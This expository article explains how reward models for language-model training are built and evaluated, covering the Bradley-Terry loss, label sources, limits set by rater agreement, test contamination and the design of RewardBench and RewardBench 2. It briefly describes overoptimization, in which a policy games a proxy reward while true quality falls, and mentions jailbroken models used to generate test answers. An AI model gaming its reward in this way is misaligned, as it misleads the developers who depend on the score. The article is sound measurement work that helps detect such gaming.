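# Measuring whether reward models track intended quality

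## What a reward model is and what it is meant to track

A reward model gives a numerical score to an answer to a prompt. Developers of large language models use it during training in place of a person. The language model writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training procedure adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The best-known such procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward model learns from people's comparisons of answers. RLHF, which became famous with ChatGPT, is now one of several stages in post-training, the work that turns a model trained to continue text into a usable assistant.

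Nobody can write a formula for a good summary or a tactful reply, so training needs another way to score answers. OpenAI researchers write in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) that when human judgment defines a task, the only way to learn about the reward is to ask people. But people cannot judge answers as fast as training produces them. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a reinforcement learning run takes thousands or even millions of batches of answers, and the model changes after each batch. Answers are also getting harder to judge. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), Yang, Fu and colleagues write that human evaluation costs more as chains of reasoning grow longer, and that near the limits of expert ability, evaluators may need a model's help to find errors. People therefore judge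 a sample of answers, and a reward model trained on those judgments scores the rest.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), a paper from OpenAI, shows the whole process at a small scale. The researchers started from a language model already fine-tuned on Reddit users' summaries of their own posts. They paid labelers to compare pairs of summaries of the same post and pick the better one. Some of the summaries came from models and some from the original posters. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices, about 65,000 of them, and then trained the language model to write summaries that the reward model scored highly. People preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the Reddit users' own 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%.

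### From comparisons to a score

Reward models are trained on preference pairs, each consisting of a prompt and two answers, one labeled better ("chosen") and one worse ("rejected"). Developers use comparisons because, as Lambert notes, telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than writing a good one. The labeler typically sees both answers side by side and marks a point on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Some scales have an even number of steps, which rules out a tie. Most developers then record only which answer was preferred, not how strongly. Meta tried using the strength of the preference to train Llama 2, but stopped doing so for Llama 3 when the gains shrank. Labelers can also rank several answers at once. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, they ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

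To build the scorer, developers usually take a language model and add a small output layer that produces a single number, $r(x,y)$, for prompt $x$ and answer $y$. They then need a rule that connects these numbers to people's choices. The standard rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. It gives the probability that a rater prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ as

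$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Fitting the model means choosing its parameters so that the recorded choices come out as probable as possible. For a pair with chosen answer $y_c$ and rejected answer $y_r$, this amounts to minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big).$$

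If two answers have scores of 2.3 and 1.3, the gap is 1, and $\sigma(1) = 1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$, so the model predicts that a rater will prefer the first answer 73% of the time. The loss is 0.31 if the rater preferred the first answer and 1.31 if the rater preferred the second. In the second case, training pushes the two scores toward each other and eventually past each other. With equal scores, the loss is 0.69 whichever answer the rater preferred.

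The gap between two answers' scores reflects how reliably raters pick one over the other, and does not directly measure how much better that answer is. If many raters judge the same pair and a share $p$ of them choose the first answer, the gap that minimises the average loss is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is about 1 when $p$ is 73% and about 3 when $p$ is 95%. In practice most pairs get only one or a few labels, and the model pools what it learns across similar pairs. For example, a clumsy phrase that every rater notices can produce a wider gap than an invented fact that half of them miss.

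Only differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt carry meaning. Adding 5 to both scores in the example leaves the prediction at 73%. The added constant can also differ between prompts, because training never compares answers to different prompts. A score of 4 for a poem and 2 for a proof is therefore no evidence that the poem is better. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their scores so that the human-written summaries averaged zero, which makes the scores easier to read but adds no information about quality.

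### What developers do with the score

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), which introduces a test set for reward models, lists the models' main uses as reinforcement learning, selecting among answers when a user asks a question, and filtering training data.

In reinforcement learning, the model in training is called the policy. It samples answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm raises the probability of the answers that scored well. Developers rarely let the policy chase the score freely. Stiennon and colleagues used the reward

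$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives answer $y$, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the policy as it stood before this stage of training, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. An answer that has become twice as likely as it was at the start loses $0.69\beta$. The average of the logarithm over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution of answers has moved from the starting one. The team gave two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to the kind that the reward model saw in its own training. The second reason concedes a good deal: far from the comparisons that produced it, the designers did not expect the score to be reliable.

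Training maximises a score that researchers call the proxy reward because it stands in for the quality people want. To test the proxy, they compare it with a more trusted score, the gold reward, which comes from a source such as fresh human judgments or a stronger reward model that the policy never trains on. The gold reward is the standard only within the experiment and can have faults of its own. Hard enough training can raise the proxy reward while the gold reward stalls or falls, a stage known as overoptimization.

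Best-of-N sampling uses the score without training the policy. The policy generates N answers to one prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The selected answers follow a different distribution from the policy's usual answers, so researchers can compute a KL divergence here too.

Data filtering uses the same selection to produce training data. In one version, rejection sampling, developers sample answers, often 10 to 30 or more per prompt, keep those that score best, and fine-tune the policy on them. Keeping the best answer to each prompt relies only on score differences within a prompt. Developers can instead keep the highest-scoring answers in the whole pool, but this can select worse training data because it compares answers to different prompts, and the Bradley–Terry loss does not make those scores comparable. The code that accompanies Lambert's book offers both methods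 and pairs each with a control run that picks answers at random. If the run with the reward model does no better than the random one, either the reward model or the sampled answers gave no useful signal on those prompts.

### Scalar models, judge models and rule-based checkers

The reward model described so far is a scalar one: text goes in and a bare number comes out. A judge model, also called a generative reward model, is a language model that compares or grades answers in words. The one that NVIDIA used for *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) receives a conversation and two candidate answers, reasons through the strengths and weaknesses of each, and then writes a helpfulness score for each and a ranking. Developers often give a judge a rubric, a list of criteria for the prompt at hand. In the notation of *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), the reward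 is then

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \, s(c_k, x, y),$$

where $s$ is the score for criterion $c_k$ and $w_k$ is its weight.

Judges resemble the older scalar reward models more than they appear to. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a paper on a Chinese language model, describes a judge trained on preference pairs with the same kind of loss as a scalar model. A second verifier cut the judge's training reward when the judge reached the right verdict through bad reasoning. In a trial of 200 training steps, policies trained with the improved judge scored 0.5% to 3% higher on every benchmark.

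Rule-based checkers are ordinary programs that compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or run code against tests. DeepSeek, in *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), called this kind of reward resistant to manipulation and used it wherever it could. That is fair, but a checker is still a proxy for intended quality. Yang and colleagues warn that incomplete tests can reward unintended behaviour. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that a check for correctness also doesn't settle what else to reward, such as style or length, or by how much.

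In published training reports from 2026, the usual arrangement is a checker for tasks with checkable answers and a judge, often with a rubric, for the rest. DeepSeek is a typical case. It combined rules with a trained reward model for its 2024 model, then replaced scalar reward models entirely with a rubric-based judge for *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a judge that compares every answer with a fixed answer from another company's model and averages the scores across the rubric. *GLM-5* (2026) still uses scalar scoring. It combines rules, outcome reward models (which estimate whether an answer is correct) and judges, on the grounds that each makes up for weaknesses in the others. The makers of the leading closed models have not released full details, so what they use is largely a guess.

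The evidence for the shift is mixed. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) cites several studies in which judges generalised better than Bradley–Terry models, which reduces the risk that a policy learns to score well without doing what its designers want. DeepSeek's *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) describes the biases of scalar models as severe, but found its own judge much slower than scalar models of the same size and weaker on tasks with checkable answers. *GLM-5* adds that judges' scores vary more, and Lambert reports that judges tend to score lower than scalar models on the standard tests. Developers who adopt judges anyway are betting that these test results do not determine how well a reward model will hold up in training.

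In *DeepSeek-V4*, the policy and the judge are the same network, and training improves both together. A test of the judge at one point in training may therefore not describe how it scores later.

### From intention to score

Discussions of whether a reward model tracks "quality" tend to conflate four things: what the designer intends, what raters approve of, what the labels record, and the scores the model gives. Each depends on the one before it, and each can go wrong separately.

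The summarization project aimed to produce short summaries that faithfully convey a post to someone who cannot read it, but raters can approve of something else. In OpenAI's earlier work on human preferences, from 2019, labelers liked summaries that copied sentences from the source, and they gave high ratings to output that the researchers thought was fairly poor. A reward model that reproduced those labels perfectly would not have tracked the quality the researchers intended. Stiennon and colleagues responded by training their labelers, answering their questions in a shared chat room and giving them regular feedback. Labelers then agreed with researchers on 77% of comparisons, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another (73%). This was a success, but on roughly a quarter of the pairs the researchers had no common verdict for a label to match. Agreement also doesn't rule out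 errors that everyone shares, such as approving of a confident answer that is wrong.

Labels leave out part of raters' judgments. One rater may choose an answer for its accuracy and another for its tone, but both choices get the same label. Strong and slight preferences also get the same label once developers discard the strength of each preference. The chosen answer can still be wrong, since the label marks only the less bad answer when both are wrong.

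A reward model has to generalise from its labels to answers that no one has compared, and many different rules fit the same finite set of labels. For example, if raters tend to choose the longer answer, a reward model that favours length will match many of their labels even if it ignores content. In the summarization project, differences in length explained about a third of the advantage that the larger model trained on feedback had over its counterpart trained only by imitation. With a rubric, the designer can state criteria directly instead of leaving a model to infer them from raters' choices, but the criteria may leave out something that matters, and the judge may misapply them.

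The easiest thing to measure is how well a reward model's scores agree with labels on pairs it has not seen. High agreement shows that the scores follow the labels for answers that resemble the test pairs, but it doesn't show that the labels reflect the intended quality. Agreement would have looked just as good for the 2019 labelers, who were approving the wrong summaries.

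## Choosing the labels to test against

Testing a reward model requires a set of answers and labels marking which ones are better. The labels can come from ordinary users, trained annotators, experts, a program that checks answers, several judge models, or one stronger reward model. The meaning of a high score depends on which source the tester picked.

### Labels from people

Crowd votes come from ordinary users. On Chatbot Arena, a public website, a visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for one. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) built a test from 16,038 such votes by 6,120 people, leaving ties out of the accuracy score. No single person's taste dominates these votes, and researchers can collect new ones whenever models or preferences change. But the voters are untrained and don't have to check the answers. They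 do worst on subtle qualities. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) compared crowd and expert ratings of empathy using kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The median kappa was 0.33, and the crowd gave higher ratings than the experts. A reward model that scores well against crowd votes is useful for predicting which answer users will pick, but that answer may be wrong.

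For NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* dataset (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), three to five trained annotators judged each pair of responses using written guidelines. They could search the web but not consult a language model, and the science questions went to people with relevant degrees. The team then kept the three ratings closest to one another and discarded any pair on which those three still differed widely. Kappa for the remaining ratings was 0.89. Because it was calculated after filtering, this figure doesn't measure how often annotators agree in general, which the team more or less acknowledges by listing the filtering among the reasons for it. A high score against such labels shows that a reward model follows the guidelines on pairs where annotators could agree, but it probably overstates how well the model does on the kind of pair the team discarded.

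Experts can catch errors that other raters miss, so a high score against their labels is the best evidence human labels can give that a reward model responds to substance. But expert assessment is slow. In *GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's test of professional work, experts took an average of 109 minutes to assess one piece. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) got around this by letting researchers ask their own questions about the scientific literature and vote on the answers, which brought in over 20,000 votes. The best judge model matched 65.1% of those votes. Experts can also disagree. When a panel of 105 researchers compared research ideas for *Ideation Arena* (2026), they agreed on overall quality only 56.8% of the time, counting ties as half votes.

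### Labels from programs and models

Unit tests and known solutions make it possible to label answers without raters. Frick and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each prompt from the same model and used a program to mark them right or wrong. The labels don't depend on style, and the wrong answers contain mistakes the model made on its own. The team dropped most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of answers were correct, partly because a model can guess a multiple-choice answer after nonsensical reasoning. A high score shows that the reward model can tell right final answers from wrong ones, but not that it can judge tact or any task a program can't check.

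Testers can extend this approach by splitting quality into pass/fail criteria. In *MKA* (2026), a test of AI agents on professional tasks, human raters gave the same verdict on a criterion 99.8% of the time, and an automated grader matched them 96.2% of the time. The criteria covered narrow questions of fact, quantity and structure, and raters can agree on each criterion even if the criteria together don't capture quality. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), Lv, Zhou and colleagues asked experts which of two research reports they preferred overall. Scores from a general rubric written by people matched the experts' preference 48.8% of the time, no better than chance.

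Judge models are cheap, and testers often require several to agree. For the factual questions in RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues labeled an answer accurate or inaccurate only if two judge models independently reached the same verdict. But models can make the same mistakes, so a second model's verdict may add less than a second person's would. A model's labels can also bias a test toward related models. Wang and colleagues point out that GPT-4 supplied some labels in the original RewardBench, which biased that test toward reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences.

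Raw agreement between judges can be high by chance when one label dominates. In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), four judge models agreed 84.3% of the time on whether answers were faithful to the source documents. But 86% of the answers got the same label, so judges assigning labels at random in those proportions would agree about three-quarters of the time. A reward model that scores well against judge labels reproduces the judges' opinions, but someone still has to check those opinions against people or facts.

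The remaining option is to treat a single stronger reward model as gold. It can score every answer a policy writes, which no group of people could do. To choose one, *Scaling Unverifiable Rewards* (2025) collected preferences from four annotators experienced in data visualization and picked the judge whose rankings correlated best with theirs. Such a model still has blind spots. In *Skywork-Reward*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024) used data scored by a reward model called ArmoRM, which often rated a small Llama model's answers above those of much larger ones. They suspected a bias and subtracted a fixed amount from the small model's scores by hand. Scoring well against a gold model therefore means agreeing with that model, including where it is wrong.

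Researchers can avoid this problem by defining the true reward themselves, so that they can calculate exactly how far any learned reward is from it. In one experiment in *ABC-Align* (2026), the true reward is a weighted sum of 20 random numbers. The drawback is that the "answers" being scored are lists of numbers.

### Random disagreement and the ceiling it sets

Human labels contain mistakes, so even a perfect reward model would disagree with some of them. One way to estimate how many is to measure how often raters agree with each other. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, reports that its labelers agreed 72.6 ± 1.5% of the time.

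Suppose that one answer in each pair really is better and that every rater picks it with the same probability $q$, independently of the others. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate $a$ is

$$a = q^2 + (1-q)^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad q = \frac{1+\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}.$$

For $a = 0.73$, $q$ is about 0.84. A perfect reward model would therefore match a single rater's label about 84% of the time. An imperfect one with true accuracy $t$ matches the label when both are right or both are wrong, so its measured accuracy $m$ is

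$$m = tq + (1-t)(1-q), \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad t = \frac{m-(1-q)}{2q-1}.$$

A measured 70% then corresponds to $(0.70-0.16)/0.68$, or about 80%. InstructGPT's reward models scored 72.4% on labelers whose choices were in their training data and 69.6% on other labelers. The same formula converts these scores to roughly 83% and 79%.

The formula assumes that all pairs are equally hard. If 46% of pairs were obvious and the other 54% were toss-ups, raters would still agree 73% of the time (on all of the obvious pairs and half of the toss-ups), but no reward model's expected accuracy could exceed 73%. So 73% agreement is compatible with an accuracy ceiling anywhere from 73% to 84%. If the ceiling was 73%, InstructGPT's reward models had almost nothing left to learn from those labels.

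The summarization project by Stiennon and colleagues helps distinguish labeler error from toss-ups. Its labelers agreed with one another 72% of the time. Replacing a single label with the majority of three raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. By the formula, agreement would rise to about 78% if all pairs were equally hard, whereas it would not rise if the disagreement came only from toss-ups. Most of the disagreement therefore looks like ordinary error, which more labels can average out. The researchers' agreement with one another also reached about 95% on comparisons they had discussed, though discussion can produce conformity as well as correct mistakes.

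Lv and colleagues run into this problem with their research reports. Their experts agreed 71.4% of the time, and they treat that figure as a practical upper bound for any model trained on the labels, which would put their own system, at 65.7%, close to the limit. But each of their test labels is a majority vote of at least three experts. If all pairs were equally hard, a majority of three would be right about 92% of the time, so a perfect model would score about 92%. The 71.4% bound holds only if all the disagreement comes from pairs that are toss-ups. Some of it surely does, because the team deliberately kept pairs of strong reports, so the real ceiling is probably somewhere in between. Three votes per pair can't distinguish the two cases, because the share of unanimous verdicts would be the same in both, but a fourth vote can.

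A model can match the raters' majority verdict more often than individual raters agree with one another. For *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), four people graded 168 images and agreed with one another 57.6% of the time on average. A judge model matched their majority verdict 67.9% of the time.

The formula also assumes independent errors, which is harder to check. Shared errors, such as favoring confident answers, raise agreement, and a reward model that learns them can score above the supposed ceiling. The assumption that raters are equally skilled is also unrealistic, and 73% agreement could also come from one rater who is right 95% of the time and another who is right 76% of the time. Higher agreement doesn't show that raters are better. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired a second group of labelers without giving them the screening test, and they agreed with one another 77.3%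 of the time, more often than the screened group did.

Agreement on whole answers has not clearly improved since 2022. Professionals in *GDPval* agreed with each other 70.8% of the time, and an automated grader agreed with them 65.7% of the time. *GDPval* counted a tie against a clear preference as half an agreement, so these numbers can't be used directly in the formula. Agreement was highest on the weakest models, whose work is easiest to tell from a professional's. The ceiling is therefore likely to fall as models improve, so testers need to measure it on their own pairs instead of using a figure from an older study.

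Testers can raise the ceiling on a reward model's agreement with the labels by keeping only pairs on which all annotators agreed, but this makes the test easier. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), a study of hate speech on TikTok, an expert agreed with the crowd's majority label on 88.3% of all items and 96.3% of the unanimous ones.

### When people want different things

Some disagreement between labelers reflects differences in what people want rather than error. Lv and colleagues' experts agreed more on law (kappa 0.50) than on the arts (0.35). If 70% of readers want a short answer and 30% want a detailed one, collecting more votes will only confirm the split. A reward model that always picks the short answer gets a perfect score against the majority label but serves 30% of readers badly. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which separates objective preferences from subjective ones,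 concludes that some preferences are ill-defined or not universal, and questions whether a single reward model can capture them all.

In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) built a test around differences in what users want. Each of its 2,830 questions comes with a rubric of what the user wanted. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, wrote one answer that met the rubric and one intended to avoid it. Human raters gave both kinds of answer high marks for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness. On the user's own rubric, the answers that met it averaged about 4.9 out of 5 and the others about 1.5.

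Without any information about the user, the best reward model (Gemini 3 Flash again) picked the right answer on 72% to 76% of pairs, depending on the subject. Given the rubric and the user's history, it was right on 98% to 99%. The labels are therefore clear, and the reward models lacked information about the user, so more raters or cleaner labels would not have closed the gap.

A model with no knowledge of the user does much better than chance on this test. Ma and colleagues think this is because personal wishes overlap with general good sense. For example, a user with a problem at work may want advice on talking to a supervisor, which most people would consider good advice. Their data suggest a further reason, which is that the rejected answers were also somewhat worse in general, with average helpfulness between 4.3 and 4.6 against 4.9 or more for the chosen ones. Even a simple classifier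 that saw only the frequencies of function words, such as "the" and "of", could tell chosen answers from rejected ones 61% to 65% of the time. A score in the 70s on this test therefore does not show that a reward model can adapt to individuals.

Supplying the information also takes some work. The reward models did worse when the team simply added a user's past posts to the input. When a separate model first used the posts to guess the rubric, the reward models recovered and often beat their original scores.

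A test of a reward model that has to serve everyone is fairer if it keeps the share of people who preferred each answer instead of recording only the winner. If the model is meant to adapt to individuals, the test has to include some information about the person.

### Contaminated test prompts

Good labels can still mislead if the test prompts, or close copies of them, were in the training data, because a model can then score well from memory. This contamination usually happens by accident, when developers scrape text from the web or reuse public prompts. It can have a large effect on policies' scores. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers mixed three copies of six benchmarks into a model's fine-tuning data. The model averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks, compared with 42.5% for a model fine-tuned on a similar amount of clean data.

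In the one direct case involving reward models, Liu and colleagues found that about 5,000 of their training prompts overlapped with RewardBench. Their models scored slightly higher after they removed those prompts. This is reassuring for that dataset, but it doesn't show that overlap is harmless in general.

A reward model's test can also share prompts with the benchmarks that later evaluate the policy. If it does, the reward model's score may seem to predict the policy's performance better than it would on new prompts. Malik and colleagues therefore took about 70% of their prompts from unreleased user conversations and checked the whole set for overlap with twenty common benchmarks. The correctness test by Frick and colleagues is more exposed to this problem because its prompts come from five public benchmarks.

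The standard way to check whether a model trained on benchmark questions is to search its training data for runs of words that also appear in the questions. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of open language models, searched for shared runs of eight tokens (words or pieces of words). It found matches in at most 0.026% of the documents in any part of the training data, but notes that the search misses paraphrased and translated questions. For models whose training data is secret, Lambert describes an indirect check, which is to alter the test questions slightly and see whether the scores drop. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) uses only benchmarks released no more than a month before the base model. The base model is therefore unlikely to have trained on the questions, but preference data collected later can still contain them.

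## Building and scoring a test of comparisons

Besides a source of labels, testers have to choose prompts, good and bad answers to them, and a rule that turns the reward model's scores into a single number. Any of these choices can change the same reward model's result by several points.

### RewardBench, the first design

Before 2024, developers mostly tested reward models on held-out pairs from earlier RLHF preference data. Annotators disagree so often on those pairs that accuracy tops out at 60% to 70%, as Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues noted in *RewardBench* (2024). Their benchmark instead uses pairs in which one answer is worse for a checkable reason, such as a bug or a false statement. A good reward model should get every such pair right, and differences of taste can't explain a low score.

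RewardBench has 2,985 of these pairs in four sections. Most of the 358 Chat pairs compare a strong model's answer with a weak model's. The 456 Chat Hard pairs use trick questions and answers that look good but don't follow the instruction. The 740 Safety pairs test whether the reward model prefers a refusal over harmful text, and whether it prefers a helpful answer over a refusal when a harmless question merely contains an alarming word. The 1,431 Reasoning pairs compare working programs with buggy ones, and reference solutions to math problems with a language model's flawed solutions.

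The reward model scores each answer separately and is correct on a pair if it gives the chosen answer the higher score, so random guessing would score 50%. The final score is a weighted average of the section scores, in which a fifth section, made of the older preference sets, counts half as much as each of the others. Within Reasoning, the 447 mathematics pairs together count as much as the 984 programming pairs. ArmoRM scored highest of more than 80 reward models, with 89.0 overall, 97.3 on Reasoning and 76.8 on Chat Hard.

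ArmoRM scored 97.3 on these RewardBench pairs, but it seems likely that it solved many of them without finding the error in the program or proof. The two answers in many pairs had different authors and differed in much besides correctness. When Frick and colleagues took both answers in each pair from the same model, ArmoRM picked the correct one 71% of the time in mathematics and 54% in programming, which is close to guessing. Their problems were also different from RewardBench's, so the lower scores may not be due only to taking both answers from one model.

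### Building RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues published the successor, RewardBench 2, at the ICLR conference in 2026. They used classifiers to sort users' prompts by quality and topic, picked about 3,000, and cut these to 1,865 by hand. Most prompts come with one right answer and three wrong ones.

The answers come from 20 language models and some human writers. This variety guards against a bias the team measured on 977 other prompts. Reward models built on Llama, Qwen and Tulu models ranked answers from eight language models, and each group placed its own family's answers somewhat higher than the other groups did. If all the answers had come from Llama models, for example, Llama-based reward models might have scored differently for reasons unrelated to quality.

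The team made the labels differently in each of six domains.

*Factuality* (475 prompts) tests whether a reward model detects false statements. Some wrong answers contain mistakes that a model made on its own, and others come from models instructed to insert subtle errors. Two judge models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had to agree on the labels, and the team discarded the roughly 30% of items on which they disagreed. Planted errors can be obvious (one answer about cricket mentions a "bat-smacking bonus"), and reward models detected them more easily than natural ones. More than half of the items still use planted errors, because natural ones were scarce. The domain's scores therefore probably overstate how well reward models detect the mistakes that policies make in training.

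*Precise instruction following* (160 prompts) adds a constraint to a user's prompt, such as ending every sentence with an emoji, and a program checks which answers obey it. All four answers come from the same model. If they came from different models, an excellent answer that broke the constraint might be better than a poor one that obeyed it, and the label would be wrong. For the same reason, the team dropped constraints that ruined the answers, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet.

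*Math* (183 prompts) uses users' own questions, which have no answer key. The team sampled five answers from each of several strong models, treated the most common result as correct, used a small language model to compare the other answers with it, and then checked every item by hand. The wrong answers can contain basic errors, such as calling a triangle with angles of 27°, 73° and 80° obtuse.

*Safety* (450 prompts) covers requests that a model should refuse, at least in part. GPT-4o graded the answers against rubrics, and people checked every item. Recent models nearly always refused when they should have, so the team got wrong answers from older or deliberately unsafe models, or by jailbreaking. The team left out the most contested kinds of request, but the labels still reflect a policy. In one published example, the answer labeled correct refuses to explain how to build a homemade tattoo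 gun, though some developers would prefer the answer that helps.

*Focus* (495 prompts) tests whether a reward model detects off-topic answers. A language model altered each prompt slightly, and the answers to the altered versions served as the wrong answers to the original. One wrong answer, for example, discusses the environmental effects of the atomic bomb when the original prompt asked for the arguments for and against using it in 1945. The team verified this method but not each item.

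*Ties* (102 prompts) contains questions with many right answers, and needs its own scoring rule.

### Picking one answer out of four

In the other five domains, a reward model passes an item only if it scores the right answer above all three wrong ones. Random scores pass 25% of these items, compared with 50% of pairs, which leaves a wider range between guessing and a perfect result. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a related weakness of pairs. With only two possible verdicts, a judge model often reaches the right one through an unreliable critique.

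The format also makes scores lower. Suppose that a reward model prefers the right answer to any given wrong answer 90% of the time. If the three comparisons were independent, it would win all of them with probability

$$0.9^3 = 0.729,$$

so a 90% score on pairs would become 73% on sets of four, without any item becoming harder. Malik and colleagues found that reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original. On this calculation, the format could explain 17 of those points.

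But real comparisons are not independent. All three involve the same prompt and the same right answer, so if the reward model underrates that answer, it will tend to lose to several wrong ones at once. For example, a reward model that scores at random wins each pair half the time, so if the comparisons were independent, it would win all three $0.5^3 = 12.5\%$ of the time. It actually wins all three 25% of the time, because each of the four answers is equally likely to get the top score.

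A reward model with 90% accuracy on pairs can have anywhere from 70% to 90% accuracy on sets of four. Accuracy is 70% if the right answer never loses to more than one wrong answer on the same item, since each of the three wrong answers then beats it on a different 10% of items. It is 90% if all the losses fall on the same items. If every score contains independent, normally distributed noise of the same size, which is plausible, accuracy is about 78%. It is higher if the three wrong answers share a flaw that the reward model does not penalize. In the case with normal noise, the format lowers accuracy by 12 points, and harder prompts and answers would have to account for the rest of the 20-point drop. Developers may also have tuned their models to the first RewardBench. Malik and colleagues suspect this because scores on the two versions agree less closely for other developers' reward models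 than for the ones they trained themselves.

For judge models, testers have to decide how to present the answers. Malik and colleagues tried showing all four answers at once and asking the judge to pick the best, and also tried asking it to rate each answer separately from 1 to 10. Judges often gave several answers the same rating, and they earned part of a point when this happened. The published table reports each judge's score from whichever method worked better for that judge.

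Some later papers, such as *RM-OPD* (2026), split each item into three pairwise comparisons. A judge that guesses would then score 50% if each comparison counts separately, or 12.5% if it must get all three right. Scores from either method can't be compared directly with the original ones.

### Questions with several right answers

The prompt "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven right answers. A reward model should score each of them above any wrong answer and score them all about equally. If it scored "red" far above "green", training would push the policy toward always answering "red".

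The Ties score combines two checks. Write $c_{\min}$ and $c_{\max}$ for the lowest and highest scores among the right answers, and $w_{\max}$ for the highest score among the wrong ones. The reward model has to satisfy

$$c_{\min} > w_{\max} \qquad\text{and}\qquad c_{\min}-w_{\max} > c_{\max}-c_{\min}.$$

Suppose the reward model gives "red" 3.1, "green" 2.9 and "brown" 1.0. It passes both checks, because both right answers score higher than the wrong one, and the gap between "green" and "brown" (1.9) is wider than the gap between the right answers (0.2). With scores of 5.0, 2.0 and 1.0, it passes only the first check. Only this part of the benchmark takes into account the size of the score differences as well as the order of the scores.

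A judge that only names a winner produces no such gaps, so researchers who test judges have changed the scoring rule for Ties or dropped that domain. *VERA* (2026) scores Ties by which answers the judge selects, and warns that neither these results nor averages that include them are comparable with published ones. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) drops Ties and uses another 500 items to develop its method, which leaves 1,263 for the test. *RM-OPD* keeps only the 633 Math and Safety items. These choices are reasonable, but a reader who sees "RewardBench 2" at the top of a column has to find out which items and scoring rule the paper used.

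### The best scores

The 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2 has the highest average in the published table, 84.1, though no reward model led in every domain. This version is an ordinary scalar reward model from a family trained on 26 million preference pairs, according to *Human-AI Curation Synergy*. It scored higher than much larger general-purpose models acting as judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro (79.5) and Claude Opus 4 (76.5).

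| Domain | Prompts | Best score | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | 87.2 | LMUnit (Qwen2.5, 72B) |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | 66.3 | Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1, 8B) |
| Math | 183 | 89.8 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Safety | 450 | 96.9 | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 |
| Focus | 495 | 98.4 | Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1, 8B) |
| Ties | 102 | 90.6 | LMUnit (Llama 3.1, 70B) |

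Focus and Safety are nearly solved, but this may be partly because of how the team made the wrong answers in these domains, using an altered prompt or, often, a weak or jailbroken model. Precise instruction following is the hardest domain, and the one where the same model wrote all four answers.

The final score is a plain average of the six domains, so one Ties prompt counts almost five times as much as one Focus prompt. This weighting puts Gemini 2.5 Pro ahead of the Qwen-based 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2, 79.5 to 78.4. If every prompt counted equally, Gemini would lose by about 80 to 84, because it trails in Factuality, Safety and Focus, the three largest domains. Neither weighting is correct in general. For a developer who mainly wants a reward model for mathematics, the Math score is more useful than either average.

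Averages also hide differences that come from training data. Malik and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter Tulu model on two collections of preference pairs and got similar averages of 63.5 and 66.7. The first version scored 74.3 on Factuality and 71.3 on Focus, while the second scored 62.9 and 93.7. *VERA*'s method for adapting a judge to new preferences improved every domain except Safety, where the 8-billion-parameter judge fell from 81.4% to 50.4%.

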